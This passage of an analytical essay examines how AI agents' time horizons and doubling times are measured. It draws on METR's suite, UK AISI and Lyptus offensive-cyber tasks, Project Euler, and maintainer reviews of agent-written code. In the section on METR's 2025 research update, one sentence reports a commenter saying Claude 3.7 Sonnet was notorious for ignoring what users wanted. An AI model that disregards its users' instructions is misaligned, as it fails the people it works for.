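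SWE-bench Verified was also in the study, with the annotators' estimates that had made its doubling time suspiciously short in the original paper.

The doubling time depends on the ratio between the times of long and short tasks, and for some benchmarks that ratio is mostly assumed. One example is Mock AIME, which imitates an American mathematics contest and allows 180 minutes for 15 questions, an average of 12 minutes each. Kwa assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which makes them about 24 and 5 minutes. He then divided each question's time by the estimated chance that someone who gets roughly 10 questions right would solve it, from 98% for the first question to 10% for the last. If the first question is the shortest and the last the longest, the resulting times run from 5 minutes to 4 hours, a factor of 49 instead of 5. The division increases the range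 of task lengths from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. Without it, the doubling time would be roughly seven months instead of about three.

Dividing by the success rate is a defensible way to define the length of a task that few people can do, but METR doesn't do it on its own suite. The doubling times for Mock AIME and METR's suite therefore use different definitions of task length and are less comparable than their closeness suggests.

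Many of the horizons are also longer than any task in the benchmark. METR's longest time rating for a LiveCodeBench task is 80 minutes, so a two-hour horizon on that benchmark is an extrapolation. Extrapolation is less of a problem for the doubling times, because METR computed them only over the range of task lengths that each benchmark covers.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, criticise METR's study for relying on separate rules of thumb for each benchmark. Their method needs no new human times. It uses item response theory to estimate the difficulty of tasks from several benchmarks together, based only on which models passed which tasks. On METR's tasks, which have human times, each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time (R² = 0.81). They apply the same conversion to the other benchmarks and find that the horizon doubles about every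 six months.

The predicted times can be quite accurate. On Cybench, a set of hacking contests, 92% of them were within a factor of two of the fastest human solution time, though this covers only the tasks that at least one model had solved. Because the conversion into minutes comes from METR's tasks, Liu and colleagues' doubling time is hardly the independent support for METR's that they present it as. The method also can't show whether software is a special case, because it assumes that human time relates to difficulty in the same way in every domain. If agents found two-minute desktop tasks as hard as 100-minute programming tasks, the method would rate the desktop tasks at 100 minutes.

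### Levels and growth rates

The differences in level are too large for errors in the human times to explain. Epoch AI had already argued, in an essay on METR's original paper, that horizons vary by many orders of magnitude with the choice of task. One of its examples is Tamay Besiroglu's calculation that, measured on chess alone, programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, and today's would have horizons of decades. Epoch AI acknowledges that the conversion from chess ratings to time is speculative, but nobody in 1993 would have concluded from such a chess horizon that computers could do a day's work in general.

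Epoch AI's other example of a very long horizon, finding information in a text that would take a person days to read, is less convincing. Searching a huge text isn't a long task under METR's definition, because many people could each search a part of it. Short horizons are better documented. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours on METR's original suite.

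Epoch AI concludes that METR's paper does not show that AI can do most things people can do in an hour. By some measures, only about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and software tasks are a small part of those. Epoch AI puts more weight on the doubling time than on the level of the horizon.

The July 2025 results are mostly consistent with that emphasis. Apart from driving, the doubling times differ by about a factor of three, while the horizon levels differ by up to a factor of 100. Much of the threefold difference could come from assumed slopes and human times. The study is therefore decent evidence that horizons were doubling within months, not years, on several kinds of benchmark, but poor evidence for ranking those benchmarks by doubling time.

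That is much less certain to hold for work without benchmarks. People tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, and METR acknowledges that this could bias its sample toward fast-moving domains. Kwa says the same of METR's own tasks, which its researchers mostly pick because models can't do them yet but might in a year or two. Benchmark tasks are also nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. METR was limited to benchmarks with public scores for many leading models, and developers have little reason to report scores that aren't improving.

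Driving is the only domain in the study where the data come from ordinary use, so it is the only one unaffected by how benchmarks were selected. Its horizon took 20 months to double, which is three to ten times slower than in the other domains. This result can't establish a general rule, because it comes from a single product with unreliable data and driving differs from office work in many other ways. The study did not cover management or nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Other teams later built their own timed suites for some of the missing fields.

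### Computer use after 2025

METR couldn't tell in 2025 whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stagnate, because computer use was the only such domain in its data. Newer scores allow a rough answer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the revised version of the original OSWorld tasks but completed only 20.6% of 108 new ones, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours.

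Comparing two benchmarks with different task lengths also gives an estimate of the missing slope. Claude Opus 4.8's log-odds of success fall from 1.62 on the old 155-second tasks to −1.35 on the new 96-minute tasks, which are 5.2 doublings longer. The slope is therefore 0.57 per doubling, close to the 0.6 that METR had assumed. With METR's value, and again treating all tasks in a benchmark as equally long, the model's horizon is 17 minutes based on the old tasks and 20 minutes based on the new ones. This is about ten times the spring 2025 level, so the horizon doubled roughly every four months.

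The estimate is fragile, partly because the new tasks are different in kind as well as longer. Their designers chose tasks with features that trip agents up, such as messages that change the assignment halfway through. An agent also has to satisfy all of the roughly 27 checkpoints in each task, as Epoch AI explains, and with partial credit Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%. The estimate also depends on the set-up. A later leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page lists Claude Opus 5 twice at maximum effort, with 44% and 31% of tasks completed. The same conversion gives horizons of 74 and 39 minutes, nearly a doubling apart for the same model.

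The older benchmark has also changed over time. According to Epoch AI's review, its developers revised most of the task instructions in July 2025 and about another 10% since. Repairing faulty tasks raises scores even if the agents have not improved, and a rise from 60% to 65% counts as a third of a doubling of the horizon. The review also found that agents need only a command line for about 15% of the tasks and can replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. Some of the growth in "computer use" is therefore growth in programming, so it is weaker evidence about work outside software.

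Even so, horizons for computer use clearly grew, though they don't seem to have caught up with those on METR's suite. Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than Claude Opus 4.8, already had a 12-hour horizon on that suite, about 40 times as long as these estimates for desktop work.

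## Horizons measured on purpose-built suites outside METR's

Horizons computed from existing benchmarks often depend on human times and slopes that researchers had to assume. Several other teams, working mostly in cybersecurity and mathematics, have collected a human time for every task and a result for every attempt, and applied METR's method to those data. Their doubling times range from two and a half to almost ten months.

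### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has its own suite of narrow cyber tasks, each of which requires the model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It focuses on 80% horizons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes.

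AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, that were far above both trends.

The reliability level doesn't explain the drop from 8 to 4.7 months, because the November estimate was 8 months at both 50% and 80% success. AISI describes the change as an acceleration. The February trend starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, but AISI gives no start date for the November trend. If both start in September 2024, the November trend implies about 1.75 doublings in 14 months and the February trend about 3.6 in 17 months, so the horizon would have grown nearly fourfold in three months. That is possible, since developers released several strong models that winter, but an earlier start for the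 November trend would explain part of the drop without such fast growth.

The November trend also had fewer models, so a few new points could move it a long way. AISI checked the February trend by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model produced the result. This is a weaker test of whether the last few models produced it together, because leaving out one keeps the others in. The range is also not a confidence interval, and it does not account for errors in the human times.

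Those errors could be largest for the longest tasks, where they matter most. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human baselines for them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed its limit on how much the model could write.

A perfect score on six tasks is weak evidence of how long a model's horizon is. A model that can do 80% of all tasks of that length would be able to do all six in a random sample about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ = 0.26). So the 80% horizon of a model with a perfect score could be about as long as these tasks or many times longer. AISI therefore doesn't claim to know whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

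The evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend is better established because it doesn't come from AISI's tasks alone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which the model is around seven months ahead of trend. At AISI's February rate, seven months is 1.5 doublings, which is equivalent to a horizon nearly three times as long as expected.

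AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview on its two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack in many steps. The later version did better and was the first model to complete both ranges. A trend fitted with one release date per model places such gains at the original date, or omits them if nobody tests the model again.

### Offensive security, measured twice

An earlier study of the same field, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), began as one software engineer's hobby project. It used 552 tasks from five datasets, with estimated human completion times from under a second to 25 hours. Peters found a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's result for software, but the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of only six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure at the time.

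Most of the human times were estimates. For the 40 hardest tasks, which come from international hacking contests, Peters used the time the first team took to submit a solution. He wrote the 200 shortest tasks himself and timed some of them. For the other 312, he estimated a few times, had a language model extend the estimates to more tasks, reviewed the results and repeated the process. He relied on the model most for the long, complex tasks, where his own knowledge was insufficient.

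The contest times probably explain much of the gap in level, because the first team to solve a problem is among the fastest in the world. Peters also used these times as reference points for other tasks. He had no such reference points for the shortest tasks, so the error probably varies across tasks and may also have distorted the doubling time.

Live contests can supply better human times. In Cyber Apocalypse, a March 2025 competition, 3,994 human teams solved at least one challenge, and two AI teams entered four agents. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) computed a 50% horizon from the results, using the times of the top 1% of human teams. It covers only one date, so it gives no doubling time.

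Peters fitted his trend to seven models, from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of them released between March 2022 and June 2024. Each model attempted each task once. A straight line on the logarithmic scale fitted the seven horizons well (R² = 0.94), but he gave no confidence interval. He thought chance probably explained why a small model, o4-mini, came out slightly ahead of OpenAI's larger o3.

*Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes what a second study should fix. All the long tasks in the first had come from contests, so Peters and Jack Payne, who led the new work, planned to add real-world software vulnerabilities. They also planned three to five attempts per task and time estimates from a professional. Peters says in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, a report to his funders, that the project led to Lyptus Research, an Australian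 non-profit.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes a study Lyptus published in 2026 that used seven benchmarks, 15 models and a new set of 291 tasks. Ten security professionals helped calibrate the times for the new tasks. The study found that the 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months across models released since 2019 and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. The two best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

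The second study's long-run doubling time is therefore almost twice the first's, although they share five benchmarks and an author. GPT-2 seems to be the main reason for the difference. In Peters's first study, a line that reaches six minutes in June 2025 and doubles every five months puts GPT-2's horizon at about 0.03 seconds in November 2019, far below the shortest task in the suite. In the second study, GPT-2's horizon was 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

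The newest models' measured horizons also rose between the studies, but by much less than GPT-2's. Extrapolating back from 3.2 hours in February 2026 at 5.7 months per doubling gives a little over an hour for June 2025, perhaps ten times the six minutes that Peters had measured, while GPT-2's horizon rose about a thousandfold. The gap between GPT-2 and the best models of mid-2025 therefore shrank from about 13 doublings to about 7, which is enough to lengthen the doubling time from five months to nearly ten.

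On METR's tasks, a plausible error in GPT-2's horizon changes the long-run doubling time by only about a fifth, but the uncertainty is far larger in cybersecurity. GPT-2's horizon on cybersecurity tasks depends on how a researcher times commands that an expert types in a few seconds, and on the shape of the fitted curve at the edge of the data. The 5.7-month doubling time doesn't depend on GPT-2, so it deserves more trust.

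Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens Lyptus's doubling time by 42%, close to the 41% drop between AISI's two estimates. The similarity may be a coincidence, but Lyptus's result shows that a change of start date alone could produce a drop of that size.

### Token budgets and the trend

Both cyber suites limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can read and write on each task. The limit is 2.5 million at AISI and 2 million in Lyptus's main results. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens, with the same tasks and human times, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's own rate.

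The token budget also affects the measured doubling time. AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens. A strong model that has gone wrong can use the extra tokens to try something else, while a weak one mostly wastes them. A fixed low limit therefore lowers the newest models' measured horizons most, which makes the measured doubling time too long.

At 5.7 months per doubling, the horizon would double about 3.7 times in the 21 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3 Codex. If 10 million tokens added 1.8 doublings for the newer model and none for GPT-4o, the doubling time would fall to about 3.8 months. GPT-4o would probably gain something, so the true effect should be smaller. Lyptus thinks its results still understate the rate of progress.

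Any token budget may be arbitrary. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 attempted the two cyber ranges with different amounts of computing. Performance rose steadily with the logarithm of that amount, with no observed plateau. AISI has tested models on the ranges with up to 100 million tokens, 40 times its limit for time horizons, and expects more tokens to improve performance further.

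AISI keeps the limit low so that models from different years are comparable, and because success rates without it are too high to compute a horizon. The resulting trend describes models under a fixed constraint, which is reasonable to measure. Estimating what an attacker could do with the best available model and a large budget requires a different trend, which is probably steeper.

### Project Euler

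Project Euler is a website that publishes computational mathematics problems, each with a single numerical answer that takes both mathematical insight and programming to find. The site records how long after publication each registered user first submits the right answer. Another project, MathArena, has run many models on recent Project Euler problems. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, combined the human times and model results for 50 problems and fitted METR's logistic curve to the results of 25 model configurations.

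The 50% horizon of the best models rose from 0.09 hours (about five minutes) for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Seven models set a new record during that year, and a line through their horizons gives a doubling time of about 75 days, the shortest in any of these studies. Holmes and Schmitt give no interval for this doubling time and call it a descriptive statistic, not a stable law of progress.

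Their published horizons allow some checks. Refitting the line through the same seven models with one change at a time gives these doubling times:

| Version | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| As published | 75 days |
| 80% horizons | about 80 days |
| Constant-hazard curve instead of the logistic | about 80 days |
| Without Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 90 days |

The reliability level and the choice of curve have little effect on the measured doubling time. The first model has a larger effect, because Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in only 15% of its attempts and o4-mini, released three weeks later, had a horizon four times as long. Growth over this year was still fast in every version.

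The human times are the weaker part. The clock starts when the site publishes a problem, so someone who first looks at it two days later has a recorded time of at least two days. To avoid such cases, Holmes and Schmitt use the geometric mean of the five fastest solvers' times. These solvers are very fast, so the horizons are probably too short compared with METR's, which are based on hired professionals' times.

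The choice to count the five fastest solvers has a large effect on the length of the horizon. GPT-5.4's horizon is 2.7 hours if only the fastest solver counts, 4.3 hours with the fastest five, 18 hours with the fastest twenty and 107 hours with the fastest fifty. Holmes and Schmitt consider the larger groups unreliable because they include many late starters.

The breadth of the solver group probably affects the doubling time too. Going from five solvers to fifty makes the typical problem 7.6 times as long but GPT-5.4's horizon 25 times as long, so long problems lengthen proportionally more than short ones. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's horizon rose only 7.6-fold, like the typical problem's length, the doubling time between these two models would fall from 62 to 47 days. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon rises only 11-fold, so the size of this effect is uncertain, but a broader group of solvers seems more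 likely to shorten the doubling time than to lengthen it.

Unlike in METR's suite, the models also didn't all attempt the same problems. MathArena stops testing a model on new problems once its developer releases a successor, so Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 28 of the 50 problems and GPT-5.4 attempted all of them. An easy batch among the later problems would therefore raise only the newer models' horizons.

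The opposite error is also possible, because some of the fastest human solvers may have used AI tools, more often on the later problems. The recorded times for those problems would then be too short, which would understate the newer models' time horizons.

The suite has few problems at the top of its range. For each of the three strongest models, only three or four of the 50 problems take humans longer than the model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 3.4 hours, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 9.3 hours.

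As in cybersecurity, the set-up around a model affects its measured horizon. Grok 4 Fast had a horizon of 0.32 hours on its own and 1.73 hours inside a scaffold that broke problems into parts and could retry them. The difference is 2.4 doublings, or six months of progress at the measured rate. However, the results aren't directly comparable, because some of the scaffolds also told the model whether its answer was right, and the number of attempts differed. Holmes and Schmitt leave the scaffolded results out of the trend.

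Holmes and Schmitt warn that their horizons are specific to the benchmark and depend on the human baseline, the kind of problem and the mix of attempts. A 4.3-hour horizon on Project Euler doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 can do half of the mathematics that takes a mathematician about four hours. They note that models solve most of these problems but have not visibly sped up mathematical research. They suggest that one reason is that people spend much of their time on a Project Euler problem writing and debugging code, which models do quickly.

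### Comparing the doubling times

The table puts the results beside METR's own, from the TH1.1 suite before the March 2026 correction.

| Study | Period | Success level | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | start not given | 50% and 80% | 8 months | none given |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 4.1–5.0 (one model left out) |
| Peters | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months | none given |
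| Lyptus, all models | 2019 to early 2026 | 50% | 9.8 months | none found |
| Lyptus, recent models | 2024 to early 2026 | 50% | 5.7 months | none found |
| Holmes and Schmitt | March 2025 to March 2026 | 50% | 2.5 months | none given |
| METR | 2023 to late 2025 | 50% | 4.3 months | 3.5–5.3 (95% interval) |
| METR | 2024 to late 2025 | 50% | 2.9 months | none given |

Lyptus's two doubling times come from the same tasks and differ because they cover different periods. The reliability level makes little difference where it can be checked. AISI's November estimate was the same at 50% and 80% reliability, and the Project Euler estimates at those two levels differ by only a few days.

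The effect of task choice is harder to isolate. For models since 2024, at 50% success, the horizon doubled every 5.7 months on Lyptus's tasks and every 2.9 months on METR's. Agents may have improved more slowly at offensive security than at software engineering, but the two trends also include different models and end at different dates, and Lyptus's token limit could account for a good part of the gap.

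AISI's comparison is better matched. At 80% success and from late 2024 onward, it estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months on its own cyber tasks and 4.2 months from METR's data. The half-month gap is no larger than the change from leaving out a single model, so it isn't evidence that cyber tasks have a different doubling time. AISI may also be underestimating growth on its tasks because of its token limit.

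For Project Euler, two models make a direct comparison possible. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out 182 days apart, and both have horizons on both suites:

| | Project Euler | METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.4 hours | 12.0 hours |
| Doubling time | 70 days | 104 days |

The two doubling times now cover the same models, period and success level, so the remaining difference could come from the tasks, the human times, the set-up or chance. METR's figure for GPT-5 predates METR's correction. If the correction lowered that figure by the full 20%, the doubling time on METR's tasks would be 88 days. On Project Euler, the doubling time would be 170 days if GPT-5's horizon were at the high end of its interval and Claude Opus 4.6's were at the low end. Horizons may be growing faster in mathematics, but the results for these two models aren't enough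 to establish that.

The levels differ more clearly. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks, 3.4 hours on Project Euler and 3.2 hours on Lyptus's cyber tasks. Some of that difference comes from who set the human times, since the fastest five solvers of a Project Euler problem are a much stricter standard than METR's hired professionals. Researchers would have to time the same kind of people on all three suites and run the models with the same token budget to find out how much comes from the tasks themselves.

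## Messier tasks and real work

The tasks in the timed suites are self-contained, and a program can score almost all of them. Ordinary work often involves missing information, changing circumstances and results that a person has to judge. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the nature of the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence.

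The doubling time is the same for messy work as for clean tasks if the ratio between the two horizons is constant, but longer for messy work if the clean-task horizon pulls further ahead. For example, if the horizon on clean tasks doubles every four months and its ratio to the horizon on messy work doubles every year, the horizon on messy work doubles twice a year instead of three times, or every six months.

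### Messiness within METR's suite

Kwa and colleagues looked for such a gap by rating the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features they expected to make real work harder for agents. A task gets one point for each feature it has. The features include an environment that changes while the agent does nothing, early mistakes that can't be undone, an opponent who exploits weaknesses, unclear scoring, and no way to check an answer before submitting it.

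Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia has almost none of these features. Working out a hidden function when every query uses up resources has at least two, because the agent must seek out information and has a limited budget for doing so. Two tasks of this kind were among the hardest in the suite for their length.

The tasks' average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so even the messier half of the suite is not very messy.

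At equal task length, each extra point of messiness lowered agents' success rates by about 8 percentage points. On a fitted curve with a slope of 0.6, a fall from 50% to 42% is equivalent to making the task about 1.5 times as long. If this effect continued beyond the messiness scores in the suite, the horizon for writing research papers would be between 9 and almost 90 times shorter than for METR's average task. At four months per doubling, agents would reach a given horizon one to two years later for writing research papers than for the average task.

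The penalty may be too large, because Kwa and colleagues chose features that they thought models of the time struggled with. For the same reason, it may not apply to much older or newer models.

Success rates improved similarly on clean and messy tasks. Among tasks shorter than an hour, they rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the cleaner half and the messier half of the tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found no plateau in the messier half.

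But equal gains in success rates don't imply equal doubling times. Suppose success rose from 40% to 80% on the cleaner tasks and from 10% to 50% on the messier ones. With a slope of 0.6 in both halves, the horizon would have doubled every 9.4 months on the cleaner tasks and every 7.6 months on the messier ones. The result is therefore good evidence against a plateau but only rough evidence that the doubling times are the same.

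Messiness can also slow the growth of horizons even if the penalty for it stays constant over time. Longer tasks in METR's suite tend to be messier, and this tendency may be stronger in ordinary work. If each doubling of task length added half a messiness point more in ordinary work than in the suite, each doubling would add about 27% more difficulty than it does in the suite, and a four-month doubling time would become five months. Comparing the less messy and messier halves of METR's suite can't rule this out, because the suite has few short, messy tasks and no very messy ones.

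Making a task messier doesn't always make it harder for an agent. Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents, scrambled the file names and removed the report's name from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report's exact name as given in the question, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. When the question didn't name the report, o1 searched more widely.

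This is only one task, and with about a hundred runs in total, the rise could be due to chance. It does show that the human time already reflects some of the difficulty that messiness adds. If messiness slows people as much as it hinders agents, the recorded task length rises and the horizon does not necessarily fall.

### Passing the tests and being ready to use

Another way to measure the gap is to score the same work twice, once with a program and once with a person. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this with 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each one, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the tests that the developers had written for their own solutions.

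The agent passed those tests in 38% of its runs, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions, one per issue, and found that the project could use none of them as they stood, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed.

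The strict standard probably shortens the horizon by at least a factor of three. If we treat every issue as 1.3 hours long and use a slope of 0.6, a 38% success rate gives a 50% horizon of about 44 minutes. An 18% success rate gives a horizon of about 14 minutes, and a true rate that high would produce no successes in 15 attempts only one time in twenty.

A solution that is not ready to use can still save a lot of work. METR estimated that the four solutions that passed the tests needed 26 minutes of repairs on average, about a third of the time the original work took. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing.

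The study tested only one model, so it provides no information about growth. A commenter on *METR Research Update*, the study's forum version, warned against relying on the absolute numbers and wanted to see a newer model tested, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) repeated the comparison with five models and real maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change, and merging it into main adds it to the project's official version.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They did not know which changes came from an AI, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests.

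The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68. The adjusted approval rates were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the agents' success rates on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

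Approval also rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than success on the tests, though METR considers this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when the analysis includes only models that led the field at release. In one of the three projects, approval rose faster than test success.

A constant penalty would also produce slower growth in percentage points. The share of tasks on which the models passed the tests rose from about 32% to 66% in 15 months, or 27 points a year. If maintainers always approved 57% of the passing changes, roughly the adjusted average, approval would rise by about 12 points a year less than test success, with no decline in the quality of the passing changes.

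A constant approval rate can shorten the horizon a great deal. If people can use a share q of the work that passes the tests, whatever the task length, an agent has to pass the tests 50%/q of the time for half of its work to be usable. The table gives the effect for a slope of 0.6:

| Share of passing work that is usable | Required success rate on the tests | Reduction in the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
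| 90% | 56% | 1.3 times shorter |
| 80% | 63% | 1.8 times shorter |
| 70% | 71% | 2.9 times shorter |
| 60% | 83% | 6.4 times shorter |
| 50% | 100% | no horizon |

If q stays the same from model to model, the reduction does too, and the doubling time doesn't change. But an increase in q from 60% to 70% more than doubles the horizon, even if the agent passes no more tests.

METR also fitted horizons to both kinds of score:

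| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

Between the first and last models, the horizon doubled every 128 days when measured by the tests and every 233 days when measured by the maintainers' decisions. If the series had ended with GPT-5, the maintainers' horizon would not have grown. In METR's own trend lines, the doubling time is 9.8 months longer under maintainer review, but the 95% interval runs from 2 months shorter to 158 months longer. The task lengths also come from the same annotators' estimates that distorted the doubling time on SWE-bench Verified.

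METR doesn't claim that agents are unable to satisfy maintainers. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also fix many of the code quality problems.

Automatic scoring can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests from real pull requests can be too strict, because their authors wrote them to check one particular solution. METR's maintainers found this problem on only one of the 27 issues where they reviewed failed changes. On a benchmark with many such tests, the strongest models would reach a ceiling first, making the measured doubling time too long.

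### Workers' ratings and a nearly flat success curve

The maintainers' study covers only software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked workers in nearly every kind of occupation to rate AI output. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks, and used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They then used GPT-5 to write concrete examples of them.

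The results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation judged whether each example was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and rated five models' answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits, and 60% of the answers received such a rating.

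Task length had little effect on success. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in length, a slope of only 0.08 per doubling. METR excluded benchmarks from its comparison of domains if most models had slopes below 0.25, as it did with video questions. Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero in half of the 22 job families they compared.

Such a flat curve makes a horizon nearly meaningless. The best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks was just over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. At a slope of 0.08, a 70% rate implies a 50% horizon of about 2,000 hours, or a working year, and an 80% horizon of about a minute. One more percentage point of success would lengthen both horizons by half.

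The doubling time has the same problem. Success on 1.5-hour tasks had been about 60% in the second quarter of 2024, so it rose by 10 points in 15 months. With a slope of 0.08, that rise equals 5.4 doublings of the horizon, or one every 2.8 months, close to the published figure of 2.7. With METR's average slope of 0.6, it would equal 0.7 doublings, or one every 20 months.

Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. They also computed both measures for stricter quality standards, and the results move in opposite directions:

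| Standard | Doubling time of the horizon | Time for the failure rate to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years |
| Average worker (8 or more) | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years |
| Better than average (9) | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years |

By the doubling time, models improved fastest at producing superior work. By the failure rate, they improved slowest at it.

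Comparing success at a fixed task length is a fairer way to set the workers' tasks against METR's, because it doesn't require dividing by a tiny slope. The log-odds of success on the workers' tasks rose by about 0.35 a year. On METR's tasks, with a slope of 0.6, they rise by about 1.0 a year if the horizon doubles every seven months and by 1.8 if it doubles every four. By this measure, models improved a third to a fifth as fast on the workers' tasks, even though the published doubling time for those tasks is shorter than METR's.

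Some of that difference probably comes from inconsistent raters. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes that their projects had once accepted. If workers are similarly inconsistent, even perfect answers would not all get a 7. Such random disagreement flattens the success curve and hides some of the improvement between models.

Mertens and colleagues considered several other explanations for the flat curve. Their data lack the very short tasks in METR's suite, but when they removed the shortest tasks from METR's results, METR's curve was still steep. Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. The errors METR found in its own researchers' estimates imply a typical factor of about two.

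They favour the explanation that METR's research and software tasks are more clear-cut than most work. However, their slope for computer and mathematical occupations is 0.09 per doubling, almost the same as the overall slope, so the format of the tasks may matter more than the occupation. Each task description had about 150 words and contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. The average computer and mathematical task supposedly takes a person 20 hours, but much of a real 20-hour task is spent finding information, trying things out and fixing what breaks. The survey tasks leave out most of that work, but the workers may still have included it in their time estimates.

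The study is therefore broader than METR's, but its tasks are not clearly messier. It shows that a doubling time can look extremely short when success is rising slowly. It does not establish how fast agents are improving at long tasks that require them to find things out for themselves.

### Whether the gap is growing

There are reasons to expect either a stable gap or a growing one. A stable gap fits the similar gains in the two halves of METR's suite and is compatible with the maintainers' decisions. METR also saw agents make partial progress on documentation and code quality, and suggested in 2025 that these skills might lag behind the ability to pass tests but be improving just as fast.

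The argument for a growing gap is that reinforcement learning favours tasks that a program can check, like those in METR's suite. GPT-5 fits this pattern, because it passed slightly more tests than Claude Opus 4 but maintainers judged its code much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a counterexample, since it improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. METR notes that if language models can reliably judge subjective work, developers could also use those judgements in training, which would make the gap less of a barrier.

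The most direct evidence for a growing gap comes from OpenAI's own research tasks. In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam read an OpenAI chart as showing an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes, with no growth between January and July 2026. METR's 80% horizon doubled about every five months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, a 15-minute horizon would grow to 34 minutes in six months. If both trends are right, the gap more than doubled in that time, which a constant penalty can't explain.

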